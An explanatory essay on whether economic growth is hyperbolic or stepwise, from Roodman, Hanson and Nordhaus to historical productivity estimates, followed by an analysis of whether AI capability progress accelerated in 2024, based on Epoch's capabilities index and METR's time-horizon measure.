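Population growth has slowed, but output per person has grown enormously, so hyperbolic growth might continue in the economy as a whole. David Roodman, then an adviser at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, examined this in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). He used estimates from 10,000 BCE to 2019 of gross world product, the total value of what the world produces in a year.

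Roodman let the growth rate depend on output raised to a power, which he estimated from the data. A power of zero gives exponential growth, and any positive power leads to infinity at a finite date. He also added random shocks, so that a plague or a lucky invention changes the path from then on. This gave him probabilities for a range of possible futures instead of a single curve.

The best estimate of the power was about 0.55, so the growth rate rises by roughly 46% each time output doubles. The median projected date for infinite output was 2047. Bellina and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to total world output and found a similar shape, equivalent to a power of 0.5.

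Roodman took the model's prediction of infinite output as a sign that the model must eventually fail, but he thought the long history of acceleration was a reason not to dismiss explosive growth. When he added natural resources that the economy can use up, the model could end in collapse instead. The figures for early millennia are partly guesswork, because nobody measured world output then.

He also noted that recent growth had been slower than the model expected. The test that the doomsday equation failed also shows the size of this gap. If the growth rate is proportional to output to the power B, the time left before output becomes infinite is 1 / (B × growth rate). In 2019, with 28 years left and B = 0.55, output should have been growing by about 6.5% a year. It was growing by about 3%, which would put infinity around 2080.

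This calculation leaves out the random shocks, which allow slow decades followed by fast ones, so the slowdown does not refute Roodman's model as clearly as it refuted von Foerster's formula. However, the power comes mostly from a period when economic growth led to population growth, and that connection has weakened. A model that treats output as a single number cannot show whether that feedback still operates.

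### Could AI restore the loop?

The blogger Scott Alexander (2019), in *1960*, argues that the slowdown in population growth cancelled an approaching singularity. He suggests that AI could revive it by turning money into researchers. If AI systems could do research, a richer economy could build more computers to run more of them. Their discoveries would make the economy richer still, and the number of researchers could keep growing without waiting for people to be born and educated.

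AI would then replace the step that the demographic transition broke. Kendiukhov models a similar change, in which progress is exponential while humans design AI and hyperbolic once AI takes over the design. The argument doesn't require today's growth to be hyperbolic, so slow growth since 1960 is not evidence against it. But the long history of population growth is only weak evidence for it, because the new loop would work differently.

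The main objection is that slow experiments and the time needed to build factories could still hold progress back, however many researchers there are. New ideas may also become harder to find. Kendiukhov notes that models of explosive growth were unpopular among economists partly because they require returns not to diminish. If each discovery takes much more work than the last, the number of AI researchers could grow quickly without speeding up progress.

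The loop would also depend on people's choices, as it did with population. Families could have afforded more children after 1960 but chose to have fewer. Companies and governments could decide not to spend new wealth on more AI research because of its cost or risks. Birchenall applies his warning to AI too, telling readers of *Science* that current rates of progress may be real and important without inevitably leading to endless acceleration.

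## The Industrial Revolution as a change in the rate of growth

A well-known chart in economics shows world output, or income per person, over the past two thousand years. The line is almost flat until about 1800 and then rises steeply. Any exponential curve would show some of this bend on a linear axis, but the percentage growth rate also rose, so a bend remains on a logarithmic axis.

### Two thousand years on two kinds of axis

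The table gives some of the economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates of world output in trillions of 1990 dollars, with the average growth rate since the previous row. The last two columns show how high each point would be on a linear chart that starts at zero and on a logarithmic chart that starts at Maddison's first figure.

| Year | World output | Growth per year | Height on linear chart | Height on logarithmic chart |
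|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.105 | – | 0.2% | 0% |
| 1000 | 0.12 | 0.01% | 0.2% | 2% |
| 1500 | 0.25 | 0.15% | 0.5% | 14% |
| 1820 | 0.69 | 0.3% | 1.4% | 30% |
| 1870 | 1.11 | 0.9% | 2.2% | 38% |
| 1913 | 2.73 | 2.1% | 5.4% | 53% |
| 1950 | 5.33 | 1.8% | 10% | 63% |
| 1973 | 16.0 | 4.9% | 31% | 81% |
| 2008 | 51.0 | 3.4% | 100% | 100% |

The date of the bend on the linear chart means little because it depends on where the chart ends. An exponential curve bends most where it rises at about 35 degrees. If growth was steady between Maddison's dates and the chart is square, the curve reaches that angle around 1870. Ending the square chart in 1913 moves that point to the 1570s.

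A pure exponential with the same first and last values would have grown by 0.31% a year. On the linear chart, it would also look flat and then steep, with its sharpest bend around 1300. On the logarithmic chart, it would be a straight line, and it would have reached about 29 trillion dollars by 1820, some forty times Maddison's figure. Maddison's series makes 30% of its total rise on the logarithmic chart in the first 1,819 years and the rest in the last 188.

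The growth rate of income per person changed even more. Maddison estimates that income per person grew by about 0.02% a year between the years 1 and 1820, and by 1.3% a year from 1820 to 2008. His early figures are rough, and for many places he assumed an income close to subsistence. But no plausible error could remove the change, because if income per person had grown by 1.3% a year for the five centuries before 1820, people in 1320 would have lived on about a dollar a year.

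The line on the logarithmic chart steepens more than once. The world growth rate roughly tripled after 1820 and more than doubled again after 1870. Part of this gradual rise comes from adding countries together. Industry spread from Britain over more than a century, so the world total would rise gradually even if growth had jumped suddenly in each country. Economists have therefore studied countries individually to find out whether the change was sudden.

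### Rostow's take-off

The best-known argument for a sudden change is in *The Stages of Economic Growth* (1960), by the American economic historian W. W. Rostow. He argued that an industrialising country goes through a "take-off" of two or three decades, during which investment rises from about 5% of national income or less to over 10%. One or more manufacturing industries grow very fast in this period, and political and social institutions adapt so that the growth continues. Rostow dated Britain's take-off to 1783–1802.

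Doubling the share of income invested matters because it can make output grow faster than the population. If an economy needs 3.5 pounds of new capital to produce an extra pound of output a year, investing 5% of income raises output by about 1.4% a year, and a growing population could absorb nearly all of that. Investing 10% raises output by about 2.9% a year, which leaves some for higher incomes.

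Rostow's claim is much better than a claim about a knee because he said which quantity changed, by how much and when, so other economists could check whether the change had happened.

Simon Kuznets, who had helped to create modern national accounts, reported at a 1960 conference on Rostow's theory that the national data did not show investment doubling within the periods Rostow had named, or growth jumping as the theory required. Investment generally rose over a much longer period. Kuznets also complained that Rostow had described the stages too loosely for anyone to tell reliably where one ended and the next began.

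Later estimates of Britain's growth were lower too. In the 1960s, Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole estimated that British output grew by about 2% a year from 1780 to 1801 and 3% from 1801 to 1831. In the 1980s, Nicholas Crafts lowered these figures to about 1.3% and 2%. One reason was that the older estimates gave too much weight to cotton and other industries that grew unusually fast. The estimate of growth per person from 1801 to 1831 fell even further, from about 1.6% a year to 0.5%.

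Economists know roughly how much Britain produced by the end of the Industrial Revolution, so a lower estimate of growth during that period implies that the country was richer at the start. Income per person rises by about 61% in thirty years at 1.6% a year, and by about 16% at 0.5%. For the same final income, the slower rate puts the starting income nearly 40% higher, so some growth must have happened before the Industrial Revolution.

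Crafts's revised estimates still show a take-off, but a more gradual one. By his figures, growth in total output nearly tripled in half a century, from about 0.7% a year between 1760 and 1780. This took longer than Rostow's two decades and did not need a sudden doubling of investment.

### When English productivity began to grow

Output can rise simply because there are more workers. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2021) therefore estimates the productivity of the English economy in each decade from 1250 to 1860, to see when people became better at producing things.

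Their method uses wages and population, which historians can measure better than output. Because land is fixed, a larger population lowers wages. In their simplest model

w = φ + a − αl

where w, a and l are the logarithms of the real wage, productivity and the number of workers, φ is a constant, and α measures how strongly population pushes wages down. Once they know α, they can work out productivity from the other two series. If α were 0.5, for example, halving the population would raise wages by 41% with no change in productivity. Any rise beyond that would be productivity growth.

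The Black Death of 1348 and later plagues provided a way to estimate α, because they killed a large part of the population for reasons largely unrelated to wages. Between 1300 and 1450, England's population halved and real wages rose substantially. Population then recovered and wages fell, and by 1630 both were almost exactly back at their 1300 levels. If productivity had grown in between, they could not both have returned to those levels. In the seventeenth century, wages and population began to rise together.

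Bouscasse and colleagues concluded that productivity did not grow before 1600, grew by about 2% a decade from 1600 to 1800, and grew by 5% a decade from 1810 to 1860. At these two rates, productivity would double in about 350 and 140 years. So the growth rate rose twice, and the first rise came almost two centuries before Rostow's take-off. It also came nearly a century before the Glorious Revolution of 1688, which some economists credit with starting modern growth by limiting the power of the crown.

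The earlier break is the same in successive versions of the study, but the later one differs. A 2021 Marginal Revolution blog post, *When Did Growth Begin?*, preserves the original abstract, and Bouscasse and colleagues presented another version in March 2023.

| Version | Before 1600 | After 1600 | After the later break |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | No growth | 4% a decade until 1810 | Rapid acceleration |
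| March 2023 | No growth | 3% a decade until 1760 | 6% a decade from 1770 |
| September 2024 | No growth | 2% a decade until 1800 | 5% a decade from 1810 |

The later break is hard to measure because land was becoming less important for production, as steam power let people get energy from coal instead of from crops and woodland. A model that ignores this change attributes all the additional output to productivity and gives a much larger break in 1810. When Bouscasse and colleagues use land rents to estimate how quickly land lost its importance, much of the 1810 break disappears. Output still accelerated, but they attribute more of the acceleration to land's declining importance.

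Economists also disagree about the earlier period. Gregory Clark's productivity series is no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth, but Bouscasse and colleagues find that productivity rose by 96% between 1500 and 1850. Stephen Broadberry and his co-authors find slow growth in income per person from as early as 1270.

Even the assumption that growth is exponential between breaks is in dispute. *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2023) finds that productivity rises by roughly equal amounts rather than equal percentages, and that these amounts became larger around 1650, 1830 and 1930. An abrupt increase in the amounts would still leave a kink on a logarithmic axis, but productivity would grow linearly between breaks, so its percentage growth rate would fall.

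### Hanson's growth modes

Robin Hanson extended the idea of breaks to the whole of human history. His *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998) described that history as a few long periods of exponential growth, each much faster than the last. His 2000 revision used 54 estimates of world output over two million years. For most of that time, the estimates are really of population, because people lived near subsistence.

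Hanson needed a formula for how one growth mode takes over from another, and the simplest is to add the two. Suppose a small industrial sector doubles every 15 years inside a farming economy that doubles every 900 years. If industry starts as 1% of the total, it matches farming in size after about a century and then dominates. The total growth rate rises from under 0.2% a year to more than 4%, although each sector's own rate stays constant.

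The total bends upwards on a logarithmic chart, so its acceleration is real, but nothing special has to have happened when it bends. The important event was the start of the fast sector, which would have been too small to notice. Hanson found a possible example in science, where the number of journals had doubled about every 15 years since 1750. In 1750, world output took around a century to double.

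Adding the modes gave a good fit only with four of them, including one with a 58-year doubling time that Hanson could not easily interpret. He preferred to combine two modes x and y with the formula

(x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

in which a controls how sudden the transition is. The growth rate of the total is then an average of the two modes' growth rates, weighted by x^a and y^a. When a is 1, the formula simply adds the modes. When a is large, the weight shifts quickly to the bigger one. When a is close to zero, even a mode that is ten times bigger gets only slightly more than half the weight, so the transition is very slow.

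This version needed only three modes.

| Mode | Doubling time | Became dominant | Speed compared with the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE | about 150 times (animal brain size) |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | about 140 times |

The best value of a for the change from hunting to farming was 2.4, which makes that change fairly sharp. For the change from farming to industry, it was 0.094. Hanson thought this made sense, because farmers and hunters competed for the same land, while industry and farming helped each other. The low value also explains the strange date of 2020. In this model, the Industrial Revolution is only about half finished, and the world economy was doubling about every 15 years in 2000 because its growth rate was an average of a very fast mode and a very slow one.

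Hanson assumed that the next mode would speed up growth by about as much as earlier modes had. Dividing the doubling time of 6.3 years by each of the three past ratios gives a new doubling time of 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks. He estimated the next mode's date from how much each earlier mode had multiplied output before another took over. By the standard of hunting or farming, the next mode should have arrived in 1996 or 1976, while the growth of animal brains implies 2072. Counting only the growth of the dominant mode gives 2067, 2075 or 2120.

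The close agreement between the three doubling times is less impressive than it looks because one of the ratios compares the growth of human output with the growth of the largest animal brains, which Hanson admitted are not directly comparable. That leaves two transitions in output. The projection also depends heavily on the formula. With four added modes, the same method gives a next doubling time from about three weeks to four years.

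Hanson's wording became more cautious during 2000. In May he found it "hard to escape the conclusion" that a dramatic change would probably come within a century. By December he wrote that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode, although he now expected its doubling time to be days instead of weeks.

Hanson also tested the models by fitting them to data up to 1900 and forecasting the twentieth century, when output grew 37-fold. The model with four added modes forecast 35-fold growth, and his preferred model forecast 22-fold. The preferred model got the industrial doubling time almost right but put the transition forty years too late, so he concluded that the dates were less reliable than the growth rates.

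The years since 2000 are another test, and both models do worse on it. Hanson's preferred model implies growth of 5% to 6% a year, so output should have increased almost fourfold by 2025. The model with added modes implies slightly more than a threefold increase. Actual world output has a little more than doubled. This suggests that Hanson's estimate of growth in the industrial mode, from which his projection starts, was too high, though it doesn't rule out a new mode.

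Hanson suggested that a new growth mode may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. That would be a true threshold, but he did not say what size or technology the next mode requires, so the idea cannot yet be used to predict when that mode would begin.

Hanson later looked to archaeology for support in *Testing My Growth Model*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He argued that growth should have accelerated smoothly from about 100,000 years ago to the farming era, without a separate revolution 50,000 years ago. Finds of very old stone-tipped spears in South Africa and a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan seemed to fit this prediction. But they are weak evidence for separate growth modes, since steady acceleration would also be gradual.

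### Can the data separate steps from a hyperbola?

A single hyperbola is the obvious alternative to Hanson's steps, and Kremer's model of population and ideas provides a theoretical basis for it. When Hanson fitted a hyperbola to his data, it missed by 10% on average, compared with less than 2% for his own models, and it reached infinity in 2004. But his models were bound to have an advantage because they had eight adjustable parameters, while a hyperbola has only two or three.

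In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Ben Garfinkel (2020) compared steady hyperbolic growth since the start of farming with a one-off change around the Industrial Revolution. He concluded that the data gave almost no reason to prefer the hyperbola, mainly because they were so poor. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population figures from 10,000 BCE to 400 BCE all came from one speculative paragraph in an older book.

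Garfinkel fitted the same kind of equation as Roodman, but to population. A power b of 0 means exponential growth, and a positive b means hyperbolic growth. Using data from 10,000 BCE to 1700, he found that b could be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.5. He could rule out zero only after he included data from around 1750 onwards.

Giving more weight to longer intervals produced a positive b for the period before the Industrial Revolution, but almost entirely because of one data point, for 10,000 to 5000 BCE. Without that point, the evidence for acceleration in this period disappeared again.

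Including the last few centuries makes b positive, but one change in the growth rate could do the same. Suppose a population did not grow at all before 1700 and then grew by 2% a year. Fitting Garfinkel's equation to that history would give a positive b, because the population grew faster when it was larger. A good hyperbolic fit to all of history is therefore compatible with a single change in the growth rate.

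The AI researcher Paul Christiano, who argued with Garfinkel in the comments, thought continuous acceleration was more likely. He pointed out that growth had sped up even in the better-documented centuries after 1500, and that separate exponentials need more adjustable numbers. He agreed with Garfinkel about the ancient data, and gave a calculation showing how much depends on one estimate.

If the population grew fivefold between the years 1 and 1700, the same growth rate over the previous 10,000 years would have multiplied it about 13,000 times. Nobody believes it grew that much, so growth must have sped up. But if the estimate for the year 1 is too low and the population only doubled by 1500, that rate would have multiplied it about a hundredfold over the earlier period. This is quite plausible, so growth may not have sped up.

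Archaeologists have tried to improve on such guesses by counting charcoal, bones and other remains from each period. Many of the curves show a short surge, which the researchers often attribute to intensive farming, and then little growth or even decline. This pattern looks more like a step than a hyperbola. Christiano doubted that the counts were reliable when people were changing how they lived and what they left behind, and Garfinkel himself thought there was about a one in three chance that they were useless for this purpose.

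Garfinkel's other reasons for favouring a one-off change come from history rather than curve fitting. The Industrial Revolution began in Britain, although China had about thirty times as many people, which is hard to reconcile with Kremer's model. Before coal, people depended on plants, animals, wind and water for energy, which limited how much each worker could produce. Countries today can also grow at very different rates for reasons unrelated to their size, as North and South Korea have.

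These reasons have some force, but they don't rule out a hyperbola with a lot of chance variation. Roodman, whose model includes such variation, defended the general approach but conceded that growth may come in episodes. When he fitted his model to output up to 1700, output as high as that of 1820 was unlikely but not extremely so, with a probability of about one in ten. He also objected that Hanson's formula, taken literally, requires the seeds of every later revolution to have existed from the beginning.

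The Cold Takes blog post *A note on historical economic growth* fairly describes the past data as a reasonable but ambiguous fit with accelerating growth. The ancient figures are too weak to show which curve fits better, but everyone in the dispute accepts that growth became faster around the Industrial Revolution.

The choice of model still matters for forecasts. If growth follows a hyperbola, further acceleration is expected. If the Industrial Revolution was a one-off change, history gives much less reason to expect another. Hanson's steps support a forecast between these two, because two earlier jumps make a third more plausible but don't mean that one is due.

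Roodman noticed that the steps could themselves lead to a singularity. If a mode with a doubling time of 2.3 weeks multiplied output 500-fold, it would last about five months. If each later mode were 150 times faster than the one before, the next would last about a day and the one after that about ten minutes. An endless series of such modes would finish in a finite time. Hanson did not expect this because he thought growth would reach physical limits within a few decades at most.

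### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

An economist can look for signs of the process that would produce a new acceleration, instead of extending a curve. Nordhaus did this in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), which considers the idea that growth will speed up sharply once computing and AI become powerful enough. He argued that such an acceleration depends on how easily information can replace ordinary inputs such as labour.

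A formula like Hanson's shows why. Output is (x^a + y^a)^(1/a), where x is the amount of computing, y is the amount of labour, and a now measures how easily one can replace the other. Computing and labour both start at one unit, and computing then increases a hundredfold.

| | Output before | Output after | Computing's share of income after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to replace labour (a = 0.5) | 4 | 121 | 91% |
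| Hard to replace labour (a = −1) | 0.5 | 0.99 | 1% |

If computing replaces labour easily, output keeps rising with the amount of computing, and the owners of computers receive most of the income. If it doesn't, labour limits output, which can never exceed 1 in the lower row, however cheap computing becomes. Who receives the income can therefore give economists evidence of which case applies long before any explosion in output.

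Nordhaus looked at several such signs. As an economy approaches a singularity, productivity should grow faster each decade, and so should wages, because each worker would have far more capital. Capital should increase relative to output and earn a growing share of national income. Computers and software should make up more of the capital stock, and consumers should spend a growing share of their money on information products even as these become cheaper.

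Most of these signs were missing; in particular, productivity growth was not accelerating. Capital's share of income and the share of information technology within the capital stock had been rising, but so slowly that the trends would take about a century or more to produce a singularity. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near.

Nordhaus's data predate the recent advances in AI, but newer research also bears on his productivity test. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, again find that productivity in many countries rises by steady amounts instead of steady percentages, and that professional forecasters' predictions fit this pattern. If they are right, productivity growth has been slowing in percentage terms, while passing Nordhaus's test requires it to speed up.

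These results are good evidence that no acceleration is under way in the economy as a whole, but weaker evidence about how much warning people would get. In Hanson's illustration of a new growth mode, the growth rate is less than 0.4% above its usual level in 2040 and 6% above it in 2041, when a usual rate of 4% would become 4.24%. Ordinary fluctuations could hide both increases. By 2047, the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years. Signs of such a fast change should appear earlier in the sector that is growing than in national statistics, as they did in Hanson's count of scientific journals.

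## Whether AI progress sped up in 2024

Two measures of AI ability go back far enough to check whether the pace of progress has changed, and both seem to show that it sped up during 2024. One is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI compiles from multiple test scores. The other is the time horizon, from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time.

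A single speed-up followed by steady growth would be consistent with a one-off improvement in how companies train their models. If progress instead keeps accelerating, forecasts based on today's pace will underestimate it. These two patterns are hard to tell apart with only a few years of data.

### How Epoch turns many tests into one score

AI researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems. According to Epoch AI, a benchmark tends to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the leading models get nearly every problem right and researchers can no longer use it to rank them. So no single benchmark covers the whole period from GPT-4's release in 2023 to the models of 2026.

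Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index* describes a score that joins nearly 40 benchmarks together. The method resembles one that examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. Each model has an ability θ, and each benchmark has a difficulty b and a slope a. The predicted score is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

so a model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A computer then finds the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best match all the known scores at once. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if other models took tests in common with each of them.

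The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The spacing of the other scores depends on the formula. *General capability*, a forum post about such scales, compares the index to IQ, where going from 85 to 100 may not be the same increase in intelligence as going from 115 to 130.

### The break in April 2024

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* examines 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. Epoch kept the 17 that set a new record on release, then compared how well a single straight line and two lines that meet at a break fit the data. It tried 5,000 dates for the break and chose the one with the smallest errors.

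The best date for the change in pace was 8 April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it. The rate therefore increased by 85%, although Epoch's summary gives the increase as 90%.

Epoch compared a single straight line with a line that has a break, and two scores that penalise extra parameters favoured the break by factors of about 13 and 6. When Epoch repeatedly resampled the record models at random, the line with a break scored better 90% of the time on one measure and about 80% on the other. This is good evidence that a single straight line is wrong, but the date and size of the speed-up are much less certain. The 90% interval for the date runs from March 2023 to August 2024, and the speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.1 times.

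Epoch links the speed-up to reasoning models, which work through a problem in many intermediate steps before answering. OpenAI released the first of these, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024, five months after the estimated break. The gap may be a result of Epoch's method, which fits two lines that have to meet. Such a fit cannot show a sudden jump in September and can only approximate one by starting the steeper line earlier.

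The table uses record scores from Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026. The rates come from the first and last model in each row.

| Period | Models | Index | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 – February 2024 | GPT-4 to Claude 3 Opus | 126.2 to 126.5 | 0.3 |
| February – September 2024 | Claude 3 Opus to o1-mini | 126.5 to 136.6 | 19 |
| September 2024 – August 2025 | o1-mini to GPT-5 | 136.6 to 150.0 | 15 |
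| August 2025 – June 2026 | GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 | 150.0 to 162.5 | 15 |

In the year before GPT-4, the record rose by at least 7 points, since GPT-3.5 scored 118.6 in March 2022. The record hardly moved in the year after GPT-4, so the break marks the end of an unusually slow year as well as the start of a faster period.

The size of the speed-up therefore depends on where the earlier period starts. Epoch's estimate of 8.3 points a year includes the progress of 2022. When Epoch started from GPT-4 and fitted non-reasoning models separately, it found 6 points a year, which makes the later growth look more than twice as fast.

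### One kink or continuing acceleration?

Epoch's September analysis describes growth since the first reasoning models as linear, at 14 points a year. The last two rows of the table are consistent with this, but they depend on only three models. A straight line fitted through the first seven records since September 2024 rises by about 13 points a year, and one through the last seven rises by about 18. The difference could be mild acceleration or chance, since the margin of error on a single model is often two or three points either way.

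No model set a new record between 9 June and 1 September 2026. By 1 September, Epoch's trend line had reached about 165, while the record was still 162.5, near the bottom of the range Epoch expected for the next record. GPT-6 Astra then scored 167 in September, slightly above the line (Epoch AI, *GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). The public data up to that point are therefore consistent with one kink and a steady slope.

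A study of a single company suggests further acceleration. METR examined internal data at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, from August to October 2026. It concluded that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Globaia notes that METR used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index for this estimate.

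Epoch's public scores allow a rough check. The score of Anthropic's best model rose about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, then about 22 points a year up to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, 1.7 times as fast. But Claude Opus 5, released in July, scored slightly lower than Fable 5, and ending the comparison with Opus 5 instead reduces the ratio to 1.4.

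The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that someone who looked only at the public models could argue for a single step up at Claude Mythos, with the same rate of progress before and after. He thinks the unreleased models in METR's study rule this out. Outsiders cannot easily check, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful. METR also warned that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like acceleration. (METR's estimate of how much of the speed-up came from AI itself belongs to a separate question about feedback.)

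### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's measure has a more natural unit than Epoch's, because each task comes with an estimate of how long it takes a person. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes about 230 tasks, mostly in software and research, that take a person from one second to more than 20 hours. Each model typically attempts each task eight times, and every attempt either passes or fails.

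METR then fits a curve that relates a model's success rate to the length of the task:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is how long the task takes a person, h is the time horizon, and β controls how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. At t = h, the success rate is 50%. METR can calculate other horizons from the same curve. If β is 1, for example, the model should succeed 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long as h.

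A model's time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take a person, and the model may take much more or less time. A model with a two-hour horizon therefore cannot necessarily work unsupervised for two hours. METR (2026) lists the belief that it can among the common misreadings of its chart.

METR gets the doubling time by plotting the horizons on a logarithmic axis against release date and fitting a straight line. Epoch applied its two-line method to METR's data and found a break in October 2024, after which growth was 40% faster.

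### Why the starting date matters

METR's doubling times get shorter when the fit starts at a later date. If growth were steadily exponential, only noise would cause this. The table shows the doubling times for the original set of tasks and for the larger set in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). The last column converts the doubling times for the larger set into growth per year.

| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
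|---|---|---|---|
| All since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

Extending the trend in the first row for two years gives a horizon 13 times as long, while extending the one in the last row gives a horizon about 300 times as long. Both results come from METR's figures, so anyone forecasting from them needs a reason for the starting date they choose.

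Part of the difference comes from the same slow year seen in Epoch's index. On the original tasks, the horizon rose from about 0.04 minutes for GPT-2 in 2019 to 5.4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, doubling roughly every 170 to 180 days. The leading models' horizons then stayed between 5 and 9 minutes until April 2024. From GPT-4 Turbo, released that month, to Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, the horizon doubled every 109 days.

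But on those tasks, the average doubling time from the original GPT-4 to Opus 4.5 is 171 days, so the fast growth after April 2024 only made up for the slow year and returned the horizon to its earlier trend. On the new tasks, the same calculation gives 151 days, so growth did speed up somewhat even with the slow year included, but much less than the fit since 2024 suggests.

METR's later figures have hardly changed. Poleg's *Old/New* gives doubling times of about 188 days overall and 129 days since 2023, from a version that includes models up to April 2026. The figure since 2023 was 131 days in January. It should have fallen further if the newest models were improving much faster than earlier ones, although METR corrected its method in between in a way that lowered recent horizons.

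### Noise and changes in the tasks

The two middle columns of the table differ because METR changed its test, not because of progress in AI. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, then tested many of the same models again. The estimate for the original GPT-4 fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, and the estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214. Lower estimates for early models and higher ones for later models make the line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks are better, but accepts that they probably measure a slightly different trend.

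Small samples add more noise. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 of METR's tasks were one to four hours long, the range the leading models were in during 2025. *You're gonna need a bigger boat* argues that the chart shows the trend over several years but is too noisy to show changes over shorter periods. The margins of error for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although the models came out 15 months apart and Sonnet was obviously more capable. METR also skips some releases, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

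The problem is worst for the newest models. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) calls even the enlarged set of tasks "nearly saturated". When a model passes most of the longest tasks, few failures remain to show where its success rate falls to 50%, so its horizon depends heavily on the shape of the fitted curve.

METR found a mistake of this kind in March 2026. Its fitting program included a penalty that made every curve slightly too flat. For a very capable model, a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, which made the horizon too long. Removing the penalty cut recent horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier ones less. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 fell from about 14.5 hours to about 12, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

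Other reasonable choices also change that estimate. Using only tasks that METR has kept private lowers it to about 7 hours. Opus 4.6 sometimes fails very short tasks, which flattens METR's curve. If METR counts every attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a success, the horizon falls from 12 hours to 9, even though the change can only raise the model's score. Errors in the task lengths may also have inflated the longest horizons, but METR finds it very hard to estimate by how much.

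METR treats values above 16 hours as unreliable with this set of tasks. None of the tasks is longer than 30 hours. When METR released the set, people had completed only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more under timed conditions, and the lengths of the others are estimates. Globaia reports that METR's chart had reached roughly 17 hours by April 2026. The chart's last points are therefore weak evidence of whether growth was still speeding up.

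Most of these errors exaggerate the upward bend by making the newest models look better, but they are probably too small to explain all of it. If the horizon doubled every 89 days between January 2024 and the release of Opus 4.5, it would end up about 20 times as long as if it doubled every 196 days. By comparison, METR's margin of error on a single model is often a factor of two in each direction, and the alternative methods it tried for Opus 4.6 gave results that differed by a factor of about 1.5.

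A subtler problem is that multiplying the time a task takes humans by a given factor may not always add the same amount of difficulty for an AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that it does. He found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30, so a tenfold increase in time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

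The leading models crossed that easy stretch between 2023 and early 2025. This could explain some of the rapid growth in 2024, when a small improvement in ability would have lengthened the horizon a lot. It doesn't explain the later growth. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to Opus 4.5 in November, the horizon rose from 60 to 320 minutes, doubling about every 113 days on tasks where Fithian finds no such easy stretch.

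### How to tell a kink from a curve

After a kink, growth is steady, so a straight line fitted to the later models should predict new ones without being consistently too low. If growth is speeding up smoothly, the slope rises both before and after the supposed break, and every straight line eventually falls below the data. A fair test is to fit both shapes to the models released before a cutoff date, see which better predicts the models released afterward, and repeat with later cutoffs.

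Epoch's 2025 analysis compared one line with two but did not test a smooth curve, which could also have fit better than the single line. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* acknowledges that real accelerations may be more continuous than its single breakpoint.

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four smooth curves to METR's data up to December 2025: a straight line on the logarithmic axis, two curves that steepen, and one that levels off. All four fit about equally well, but their forecasts differ widely. Adding older AI models to the data produces a visible kink that the smooth curves fit poorly, but the author did not fit a line with a break because the calculations took too long.

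The best test so far is Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026). Epoch fitted eight shapes to four measures of ability and scored them mainly on how well they predicted the performance of models released in the following six months. The shapes included a single line, a line with a break, several smooth curves, a hyperbola, and separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models.

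Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models did best on average across three of the measures: the Epoch index, METR's horizon on a logarithmic axis, and an index of mathematics tests. Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast. That favours a sudden change over a smooth one. But several of the curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so Epoch could not settle on a growth rate. The separate lines also had an advantage because they sorted models by type, while the other shapes used only release dates.

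It could take a few more years of data to settle this. Suppose the slope of the Epoch index rises by 5 points a year every year. The index would be 2.5 points above a straight line with the same starting slope after one year, and 10 points above it after two. Epoch's 90% range for the next record is about 9 points wide.

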